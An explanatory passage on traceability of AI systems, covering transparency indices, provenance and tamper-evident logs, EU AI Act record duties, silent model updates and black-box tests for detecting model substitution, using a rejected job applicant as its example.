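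The companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, scoring 15% of the available points on average. They scored 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing resources and 29% for the models' impact. They were much more open about usage policies, scoring 69%. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model.

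Companies also tended to publish test results without the means to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

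Google said it withheld information because disclosure could help attackers poison training data or competitors reverse-engineer its models. The researchers add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data. These pressures only partly explain why companies withhold information, because IBM earned every point for data and computing while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

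### Whether transparency declined

The Index's mean was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but the three figures do not measure quite the same thing.

Part of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023, the team used only information that was already public. In 2024, it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

For 2025, the team rewrote the indicators. Nine are unchanged, 55 are new, and the other 36 modify, merge or split old ones. Some are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

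The set of companies changed too. xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek were new in 2025 and averaged only 21.5. Without them, the mean would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Lower participation affects the scores because reports compiled by the Index team scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves. Some of that gap reflects real secrecy, since the companies that did not submit reports also did worse, though by a smaller margin, on six indicators that anyone could check from public material.

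Individual disclosures are therefore the best evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points, although IBM and Writer gained many. Some large developers did become more secretive, but the 17-point fall in the mean score is a poor measure of the change.

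### What a high score establishes

A high score shows that a company has published specific information about its main model. IBM, for example, disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. A customer could use such a report to compare suppliers, and a researcher could use it to find claims worth testing.

The score does not show that the model is safe, fair or accurate. A company earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the results are good or bad. The scorers also worked from documents and did not inspect the companies' data or systems, so a false statement that nobody outside could check might still earn a point. A company can also earn some points without supplying the information, if it explains that another party has the information and names that party.

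Each indicator also counts equally toward the total, so publishing terms of use adds as much to the score as describing the training data well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Releasing a model's weights earns only one point, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored below the mean despite doing so. A buyer with a particular question will therefore learn more from the relevant indicator than from the total.

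As with the ISO/IEC taxonomy, none of the 100 indicators concerns an individual decision. IBM told the Index's researchers that it lacks information from deployers about how they use its models, so even IBM would probably not know what happened to the applicant if the screening tool ran on its model.

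## Traceability as a connected record from an outcome to its causes

To find out what happened to the rejected applicant, an investigator needs connected records of the screening itself. The investigator should be able to work back from the rejection letter to the score, the text the model received, the instructions that came with it and the people who approved them. Software engineers were trying to make such connections long before anyone asked for them in AI.

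### Requirements traceability

A requirement is a statement of what a program must do. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to use. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), defines traceability more broadly as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between items such as requirements, parts of a system and tests.

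For a traditional screening program, the links fit in a small table:

| Requirement | Code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject applicants with less than three years' experience | `if years_of_experience < 3: reject` | Submit applications with two, three and four years | The program rejects only the applicant with two |
| Delete applications after a year | `delete_after(days=365)` | Move the clock forward 364 days, then 366 | The program deletes the file only after 366 |

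Engineers can read the table in both directions. According to NASA's software handbook, tracing from requirements down to code and tests reveals requirements that nobody implemented, while tracing up from the code reveals functions that nobody asked for. If the program also contained a line rejecting people from certain postcodes, that line would have no requirement beside it.

Gotel and Finkelstein studied more than 100 practitioners over a year and reviewed more than 100 tools. They found that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability arose before a requirement entered the specification. The tools could link a written requirement to the code, but not to the discussions that had produced it. The people who could have recorded those discussions saw the work as optional and mainly of benefit to others, and the people who later needed the information could not say in advance what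 they would want. In practice, they relied on asking colleagues. Similarly, the table above shows how the program applies the three-year rule, but not who chose three years or why.

### When no line of code implements the requirement

Suppose the tool uses a language model and must not penalise career breaks. Its maker can put this requirement in the prompt, but no line of code implements it. The "code" column would have to list the prompt, the model's weights and the settings, which are also used for every other requirement.

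The test also changes. The maker might submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and find that those with a break score 0.4 points lower on average. Someone then has to decide whether that difference is acceptable, and that decision also needs a record because it is now part of the chain from requirement to result. NASA's upward check is no longer possible because the model's weights do not divide up by requirement.

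*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) points out that traceability in software engineering traditionally meant managing a developer's internal documents so that the software stayed maintainable. In AI principles, it instead means documenting how developers built and tested a system, so that someone can answer for its decisions.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll develops this broader sense in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He argues that traceability must establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behavior. Mechanical records are not enough unless people can understand them and the decisions behind the system. Kroll derived software requirements for traceability from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the tools available to practitioners, and found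 gaps in what the tools can do.

A tool's intended purpose is the easiest of these to overlook. The maker may have designed the tool to rank candidates for sales jobs, while the employer uses it to hire laboratory technicians. A log could show that every component worked correctly on the applicant's text, but only a record of the intended purpose would reveal that the tool had scored her for persuasiveness, which the job hardly needs.

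### The artefact, the run and the people responsible

Answering Kroll's questions requires records that different people create at different times. It helps to separate these records into traces of the artefact, traces of the run and traces of responsibility.

The trace of the artefact shows how the system was made. It records the training data, the code that processed them, the resulting weights and the prompt that the tool's maker added. Most of this record exists before the applicant applies and is the same for everyone the system scores. Tracing a particular output to the training examples that influenced it is a separate and harder problem.

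The trace of the run covers what happened on one occasion, including the inputs, the versions and settings in use, the output, any calls to other software and any changes a person made afterwards. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls for logs of inputs and outputs. If a model's results are not deterministic, the catalogue also asks developers to store the intermediate results of the computation where traceability requires them, or to justify not doing so. A large language model produces an enormous number of intermediate results for every application it screens, so most makers of screening tools would probably choose to justify not storing them.

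People can also break this trace by working outside the system. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant described colleagues copying AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. If the recruiter pasted the application into a public chatbot and typed its assessment into the notes, the tool's logs would record everything done in the tool but omit a cause of the rejection.

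The trace of responsibility covers who approved the tool, the prompt and the cut-off, and why. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture* (2025), distinguish records that software makes automatically from those that need human input, such as the reasons for an action. Records of approvals mostly need human input, so they are easier to omit. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread but that some employees resisted it. They argue that organisations have to rearrange work to make it recordable, and that employees then adapt to the recording or try to evade it. For example, a recruiter who must enter a reason for every rejection may pick the first item on a menu.

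### Provenance, reproducibility, auditability and justifiability

Traceability overlaps with several other properties that a system can have without it.

Provenance is a record of where a thing came from and what was done to it. Traceability also requires a link between that record and the outcome. The maker of a tool that scores applicants might have a complete history of the tool's prompt, with every edit and its author, and still not know which version produced a particular applicant's score.

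Reproducibility means that repeating a process under the same conditions gives the same result. Design research is hard to reproduce because it depends on subjective judgement, so *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (2026) proposes that researchers instead record what they did and why. Language models' outputs are also hard to reproduce, because the models usually choose their words partly at random. The screening tool might give the applicant 61 today and 64 tomorrow, but a good log would still show that she received 61 and under what conditions. Conversely, a tool could return 61 every time without anyone knowing who had set the cut-off.

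*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Traceable data and decisions contribute to auditability, but an auditor also needs access to them. If a system's maker keeps perfect records but shows them to nobody, only the maker can trace the system's decisions.

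Justifiability is Azarang's term for whether the evidence available at the time was enough to permit a change, such as the release of a new version. Azarang sets four conditions:

- The software package that went into use is the one that somebody evaluated.
- The rest of the configuration, including the model version, instructions and tools, is also the one evaluated.
- The evidence came from testing that configuration and not a predecessor.
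- Someone entitled to approve the release did so, for the right scope and in the right order relative to the evidence.

Suppose the maker tested version 13 of its prompt and released version 14 based on the results. Its records might trace every step, and anyone reading them could see that the release was unjustified. However, meeting the formal conditions for traceability can establish only that a manager approved the release after the test, not that the manager read the results.

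### Linking and naming the records

A shared vocabulary helps when records come from several organisations. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published one called PROV in 2013. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a score. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

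PROV connects them with named relations. For the applicant's score, some of the statements would be:

- score `wasGeneratedBy` scoring run
- scoring run `used` application text, prompt, model
- scoring run `wasAssociatedWith` screening software
- screening software `actedOnBehalfOf` employer

By following the relations back from the score, a reader can find everything that went into it and the party on whose behalf the software ran. PROV does not establish whether any of this was proper. As Azarang notes, it places no requirements on what a plan must contain, so it can describe a reckless process as accurately as a careful one. Workday and its customers might also dispute on whose behalf the software ran, and recording an answer in PROV would not settle that dispute.

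The links in a record are only as reliable as the names they use. A record that refers to "the screening prompt" or "prompt-latest" becomes misleading as soon as someone edits the prompt. Azarang calls such labels nominal, because people maintain them by convention and they can stop matching what they name. One development team's records had the wrong release name for twelve consecutive releases, although every reference based on a file's contents was correct.

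References of that kind are called content-addressed identifiers. They use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The hash can therefore serve as the file's name. If the log contains the hash of the prompt, anyone with a copy of a prompt can hash it and check whether it is the one the tool used.

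A hash identifies a file but does not preserve it, so if the maker deletes the old prompt, no one can recover it from the hash in the log. If the log holds only a hash of the applicant's text, a match with her own copy would prove that the model received the same text, but a mismatch would not show what had changed.

The maker also cannot hash weights it does not have, so it must rely on the model provider's snapshot identifier, a name meant to denote one unchanging version of the model. Azarang examined 47 delivery platforms and found none that records a content-addressed identity for the whole configuration by default.

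### Reconstructing the rejection

With these pieces, it is possible to write out the records that would connect the applicant's rejection to its origins. The details are invented.

| Record | Contents | Links back to |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection letter | Applicant's name, date | Shortlisting decision |
| Shortlisting decision | Invite the top 20 of 180; she ranked 34th; recruiter's name | Ranking, cut-off approval |
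| Cut-off approval | HR manager set the limit at 20, with reasons | Hiring policy |
| Ranking | All 180 scores; hers was 61 | Scoring run |
| Scoring run | Time, settings, raw output | Hashes of the submitted text, prompt and job description; the model's snapshot identifier |
| Submitted text | The words the model received | Her uploaded file |
| Prompt, version 14 | The tool maker's instructions | Release approval |
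| Release approval | Product manager approved version 14 with this model | Test results |
| Test results | Score differences for 500 pairs of applications | Prompt, model and test data |
| Model's history | Training data, training run, release decision | Records at the model's provider |

Without the record of the scoring run, the letter still leads to the ranking, so the employer can tell the applicant that she scored 61 and came 34th. The release approval also still leads to version 14 of the prompt and its tests. But no record connects the ranking to that version of the prompt, so nobody can establish which text, instructions and model produced the score of 61, or rule out that the tool garbled her file or used an untested prompt.

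Scoring her again would not fill the gap. If the new score were 75, the difference might come from a corrected error, a new version of the model or chance.

If the cut-off approval were removed from the record, an engineer could still reconstruct the full computation. But the applicant could not find out who decided to interview only 20 people, and so whom to hold responsible.

Even the full set of records would not show whether a career break lowered her score. To find out, someone would have to use the records to recreate the conditions, change her application and run it through the system many times.

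### Tamper-evident logs

The employer and the tool's maker both have an interest in what these records contain, and either might alter them after a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that makes alterations detectable and records human decisions and technical events in a single sequence.

Software adds an event to the log whenever somebody registers a dataset, finishes a training run, deploys a model or changes its settings. People add approvals, waivers of the usual controls, and attestations (signed-off statements on matters such as licensing). Each of these human entries includes the decision owner's name, the reasons for the decision, the model or deployment it covers and any conditions.

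The log protects itself with a hash chain. If *eᵢ* is the *i*-th event and *H* is a hash function, each entry contains

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Each entry's hash depends on the event and on the hash before it. If the maker changed the prompt version in entry 500, that entry's hash would no longer match, and replacing the hash would cause a mismatch in entry 501. An auditor can recompute the chain and find the first mismatch.

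Replaying a simple chain does not confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 500 and recalculate everything after it, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect this, an outsider needs a copy of the latest hash saved before the tampering. The researchers suggest stronger versions, with signatures from each organisation or hashes lodged with an external timestamping service, though these also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. A screening tool would need a similar safeguard because its maker runs the log.

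The proposal also covers companies that will not share their logs. The model's provider could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless fields, such as the model version and the hashes of its files. The tool's maker could then link to that entry without seeing the provider's data, and an auditor could later verify the link.

In one of the researchers' two invented incidents, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. The audit trail would show which model, prompt and settings were live that day and who had approved them. The bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice, because the audit trail records the order of events, not their causes. The researchers built a working version in Python, which shows that the logging is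 feasible. They have not yet studied whether auditors can use it or whether it changes how organisations behave.

### Agents that take many actions

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing which software tools to use as it goes. This is different from an agent in PROV's sense. Suppose the employer replaces the screening tool with an AI agent that reads the application, looks up a former employer on the web, searches the hiring company's personnel database, revises the ranking and sends the rejection. The outcome might now depend on forty actions, and a mistake in the third, such as finding the wrong company with the same name, could affect all the later ones.

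The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues covers the agent's configuration, including which tools it may call, as well as metadata about requests and responses. It has no specific event for each action an agent takes. Its format does allow additional required fields for particular uses, so a version for agents could require, for every action:

- the task and the earlier action that led to it
- the tool called, with the exact request and what came back
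- the account and permissions the agent used
- any approval, edit or refusal by a person.

The link to the earlier action matters because the hash chain only connects each entry to the one before it in the log. If the agent is handling fifty applicants at once, the entry before the rejection may concern a different applicant.

The format could also enforce rules, such as Ojewale and colleagues' example of requiring an approval before any deployment. An employer could similarly require approval before an agent sends a rejection, and an auditor could search for rejections sent without it.

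Full records of every action are bulky and intrusive. Ojewale and colleagues expect that monitoring and other continuous activity can produce millions of records. They recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. The applicant would need those fuller logs, because the mistake about her former employer would be in the text of a web page the agent had read.

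### Record duties in the AI Act

Once the postponed rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, including recruitment tools. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

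The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* lists three purposes that determine which events are to be logged: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor its system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system's operation. Explaining a decision to the person it affected is not one of them, so a log might serve all three purposes and still lack the text that the model received from one applicant.

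The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. *Article 12* requires those logs to include when the system was in use, the database it searched, the data that produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment tools. The guide *Record keeping* advises developers to decide what to log based on the system's purpose and risk assessment, and suggests unique identifiers for datasets and training runs.

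Article 12 also does not specify a format or require tamper-evident logs. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's duties into checks that an assessor could carry out, such as whether logs are tamper-evident, whether version control covers models and data, and whether the organisation has rules for deleting records. For the check on tampering, they had to draw on an international standard and an auditors' manual.

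Automatic logs also omit much of what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log may show that the recruiter opened the ranking at 10:02 and sent the rejections at 10:03, but a further record would be needed to establish whether she was supposed to review the candidates below the cut-off.

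Six months may be too short for an applicant who learns only later that software scored her, and lawsuits over hiring can last for years. Keeping every application indefinitely would conflict with data protection law, which limits how long organisations may store personal data. The employer could keep the hashes, versions and approvals for longer than the applications. An assessor could then verify a copy the applicant had saved, but could not recover the application if she had lost her copy.

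There is another gap because the duty to keep logs covers only those under a party's own control. The employer has the record of the shortlisting decision, the tool's maker has the record of the scoring run, and the company hosting the model has its server records. The hosting company is not the provider of the recruitment system, so Article 19 does not require it to keep those records for the applicant's case. Whether they still exist when she complains may depend on the hosting company's contract with the tool's maker.

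## Whether the system in use is the one that was tested

The maker of the screening tool tested version 14 of its prompt on 500 pairs of applications before releasing it. The results are evidence about the applicant's score only if the tool was still running the same prompt on the same model when it scored her. Model providers' published safety tests have the same limitation. They cover the system that the evaluators tested, and a customer who relies on them assumes that the provider is still serving that system.

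### How the link breaks

Many customers request a model by an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced it through DeepSeek's release notes and found that the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A screening tool built on `deepseek-chat` would have changed models repeatedly without anyone editing its code.

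A silent update is a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. DeepSeek announced its releases, so they were not silent updates, but a customer who looked only at the model's name would have missed them all.

A snapshot identifier is meant to prevent this by denoting one unchanging version of the model, but the rest of the system can still change. The provider may edit the system prompt, for example. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other. Providers can also add or adjust safety filters, or route requests differently. Some changes are accidental, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic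 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

The same model may also differ between hosts. A host can quantize a model, storing its weights with less numerical precision to save memory and computing power. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without stating its precision. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Evaluation results from one host may therefore not hold at another.

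### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosting services. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and whether safety evaluations identify the version tested. Four more questions apply only to the hosting services.

One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked every score to a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it is unclear how closely two raters would agree.

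The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8, though access to Meta's API was restricted during part of the study. The individual answers are more informative:

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
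| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they do not link the results to the versions customers receive. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives safety results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report does not specify which dated snapshot produced the results.

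Anthropic is a partial exception. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Whether Anthropic deserved a point in the last row depends on how strictly one reads the question. Under the scoring guide, a company must publish a mapping from the served model to its evaluation, which Anthropic comes close to doing. Abraham and Bucknall set a stricter standard, requiring a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters all match. No company offers this, and the model name in an API response is only the provider's own statement.

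Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate did the most to identify what it serves, because it names each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Naming by hash prevents a host from quietly reusing a name for something else, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the package that the hash names. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go too far when they write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is identical.

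A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, but not of unannounced updates. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but only three or four of them (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave. Outsiders who want to investigate may also face legal obstacles, because six companies' terms restrict benchmarking or contain broader clauses that could cover it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing would require disclosure within a fixed period. The disclosure requirement would help the screening tool's maker most, because the maker would learn of a change even if the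 provider thought it harmless. The paper gives only illustrative thresholds, and a provider could tune its model to pass whichever tests define them.

### What delivery platforms record

The tool's maker could keep its own record of exactly what it tested. Azarang examined whether the platforms companies use to build and run AI systems keep such a record for them.

Azarang gives four conditions for a justified release: artifact, behavioural, evidence and authority continuity. Behavioural continuity is the hardest to check for an AI system. It covers the source code, model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. The model version, for example, can change while the software package keeps the same hash. Some parts of the configuration, such as the environment label, should differ between testing and live use, so a check needs an agreed list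 of the parts that must match. In the case that prompted the research, a company released an AI system on the basis of fourteen test records, all with an empty field for the tested system's identity.

The survey covered the documentation of 20 platforms for building and releasing software and 27 for serving models and agents. None of them records a hash of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms save numbered versions of most of the configuration, but what a version number refers to can change while the number stays the same. On Vercel, for example, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without creating a new version of the deployment. Ollama's hash comes closer to covering the full configuration, since it includes the weights, system prompt and parameters, but it leaves out the server settings.

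Azarang also studied 30 public software projects to see whether they published evidence for the checks they claimed to make. Fifteen had adopted tools that produce signed statements about how a release was built. Five published the full evidence and two did not. Azarang could not assess the other eight, mostly because their release pages contained only source code and the finished packages were elsewhere. The study covers ordinary software packages, so it does not measure how often companies release AI configurations they have not tested.

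The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who had Claude models grade the platforms twice, the second time without seeing the first results. The two rounds agreed on only 78 of 108 main grades for the AI platforms. They agreed more often about the hash, and the second round found no platform that recorded one by default. In the study of software projects, Azarang changed nine results to "undetermined" under a rule added after the grading. The survey also relies on what platforms write about themselves, and it may soon be out of date. For example, OpenAI had scheduled its service for storing versioned prompts to close on 30 November 2026.

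### Detecting a change from outside

A customer who can only send requests and read the replies can still run a black-box test, which compares the replies statistically with those from a reference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

Asking models to identify themselves worked poorly. They could often name their developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or compression, and a system prompt could make them claim to come from another company. Classifiers trained to distinguish a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The two versions also got similar scores on standard benchmarks. A statistical comparison of whole replies could detect quantization in some larger models, but it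 did no better than chance when the provider used the quantized version for only a fifth of requests.

Newer tests use much shorter replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Some relays appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its replies matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open-source model.

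The method works because a model asked to choose at random from a list tends to favour certain options, and different models have different favourites. It has five steps:

1. The auditor writes five questions with fixed options, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. The auditor puts each question to the official API 1,000 times and stores the counts. This takes 5,000 requests, but the counts are reusable.
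3. The auditor puts each question to the relay 50 times, or 250 requests in all.
4. For each question, the auditor calculates how far the counts differ from what one would expect if the relay and the official API had the same preferences:

   χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

This gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.
5. The auditor combines the five *p*-values and flags the relay if the result is 0.05 or less.

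Suppose the official API returns the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the relay returns it in 10 of 50. If both returned 7 at the same rate, the expected number of 7s from the relay would be about 29. Chance would then produce a gap this large in fewer than one in ten million audits.

A substitute may resemble the real model on some questions and not others, so the formula for combining the results gives most weight to very small *p*-values:

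*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − *pⱼ*)]

The threshold of 0.05 is meant to limit false alarms to about 5% of honest relays. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, pairing each with every other as a possible substitute. They examined four of the claimed models more closely, and for each of these the test was right in more than 99.5% of audits and cost less than five cents per audit. But these accuracy figures include fifteen dishonest relays for every honest one, so on their own they show only that fewer than 8% of honest relays were flagged.

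The test often flags a relay that serves the right model with different settings. With GPT-6 Sol, it did so every time the researchers made a large change, such as adding a persona to the system prompt. This is a false alarm for a customer looking for fraud, but a useful warning for one who wants to know whether an old evaluation still applies. Passing does not show that the settings are the same, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 always passed under some of the large changes.

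*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for model substitution that is meant to allow for differences in how honest hosts run the same model. The test needs 200 replies, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints (an endpoint is one host's version of a model). When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, but in one setting it never did. The test requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, so customers cannot use it to check a closed model.

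The maker of the screening tool buys a closed model directly from its provider, so it has no more trustworthy source to compare against, but it can compare the model's current replies with earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short prompts where two or more words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, because even a tiny change to the weights can then make one word dominate. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and each later check takes only three replies per prompt, or 15 requests.

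If two words are equally likely, three replies will be identical by chance a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³), so a single prompt would be unreliable. With five prompts, this would happen on every prompt only about once in a thousand checks. In trials on small models that the researchers deliberately altered, an altered model looked more changed than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected a model's name to an entirely different model. The researchers found suitable prompts on only about three-quarters of the endpoints they searched, so the method does not work everywhere.

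Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely words, which makes changes easier to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used these probabilities to check 189 endpoints, most of them serving open-weight models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. They asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to share details, so it is not known what most of the changes were.

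### The limits of black-box tests

A dishonest provider can try to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *KBF* (2026), which proposes another black-box test, cites research showing that a cheaper model can be fine-tuned to pass such tests. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. They considered hardware attestation more promising, though it requires the provider's cooperation.

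A positive result could come from a substituted model, a hidden system prompt or an added search tool, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone cannot distinguish between them. The result also does not show whether the change matters to the customer, because the number a model tends to pick has no known connection with how it scores career breaks. To find out, the tool's maker would have to run its 500 pairs of applications again.

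A match with the official API also does not prove that the customer is getting the model described in a published evaluation. The official API may have changed since the evaluation, and an honest relay would then match it while serving a version that nobody had evaluated.

These tests also cover only the model in use when someone runs them. If the applicant complains in June about a decision made in March, a test run then cannot establish which model scored her. If the tool's maker had run checks every day since the original evaluation, it could at least say whether they had detected a change before March.

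## Tracing an output to its training data and to the system that made it

Black-box tests only work if someone can still query the system. Often people have only an output, such as a rejection letter or a picture, and want to know which training data influenced it or which system produced it. These are separate questions. The screening tool's logs may record which model wrote a paragraph about the applicant, but not which of the billions of pages in the training data led the model to write it. Finding the paragraph's wording on a web page may not identify the model, because dozens of models may have trained on that page.

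### Searching the training data

The simplest way to connect an output to training data is to look for the same words in both. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The data for one model contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

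Reading all of that for every request would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from any one position to the end of a text. For example, "to be or not to be" has six suffixes, including "or not to be" and "not to be". The index lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other, as in a dictionary. To find a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase and repeats this with the remaining half. About 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens. If the whole phrase is not there, the search ends where it would have been, and the suffix at one of the two neighbouring entries begins with the longest partial match.

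OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest match starting at each position in the output. It drops matches that run past the end of a sentence, begin or end inside a word, or lie within a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match. A low product usually means that the match is long and its words are rare. The tool keeps the matches with the lowest products, about 23 of them for an output of 450 tokens.
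3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt together with the model's response.

On 98 real conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. It covers all the training data, but the documents it displays are not always useful. Liu and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's grades mostly agreed with a human expert's, then used it to grade the documents. It rated 63% of the top-ranked ones relevant.

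The search also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool performed far worse than a rival method.

Anyone with a model's full training data could build such an index. The screening tool runs on a closed model, so only the provider could build one for it, and providers disclose very little about their training data.

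### Why a match is not a cause

A training document can match a model's output exactly without having made any difference to it. For example, if a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, a search would find those words in many training documents. Deleting any one of them would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged, because the others contain the same fact.

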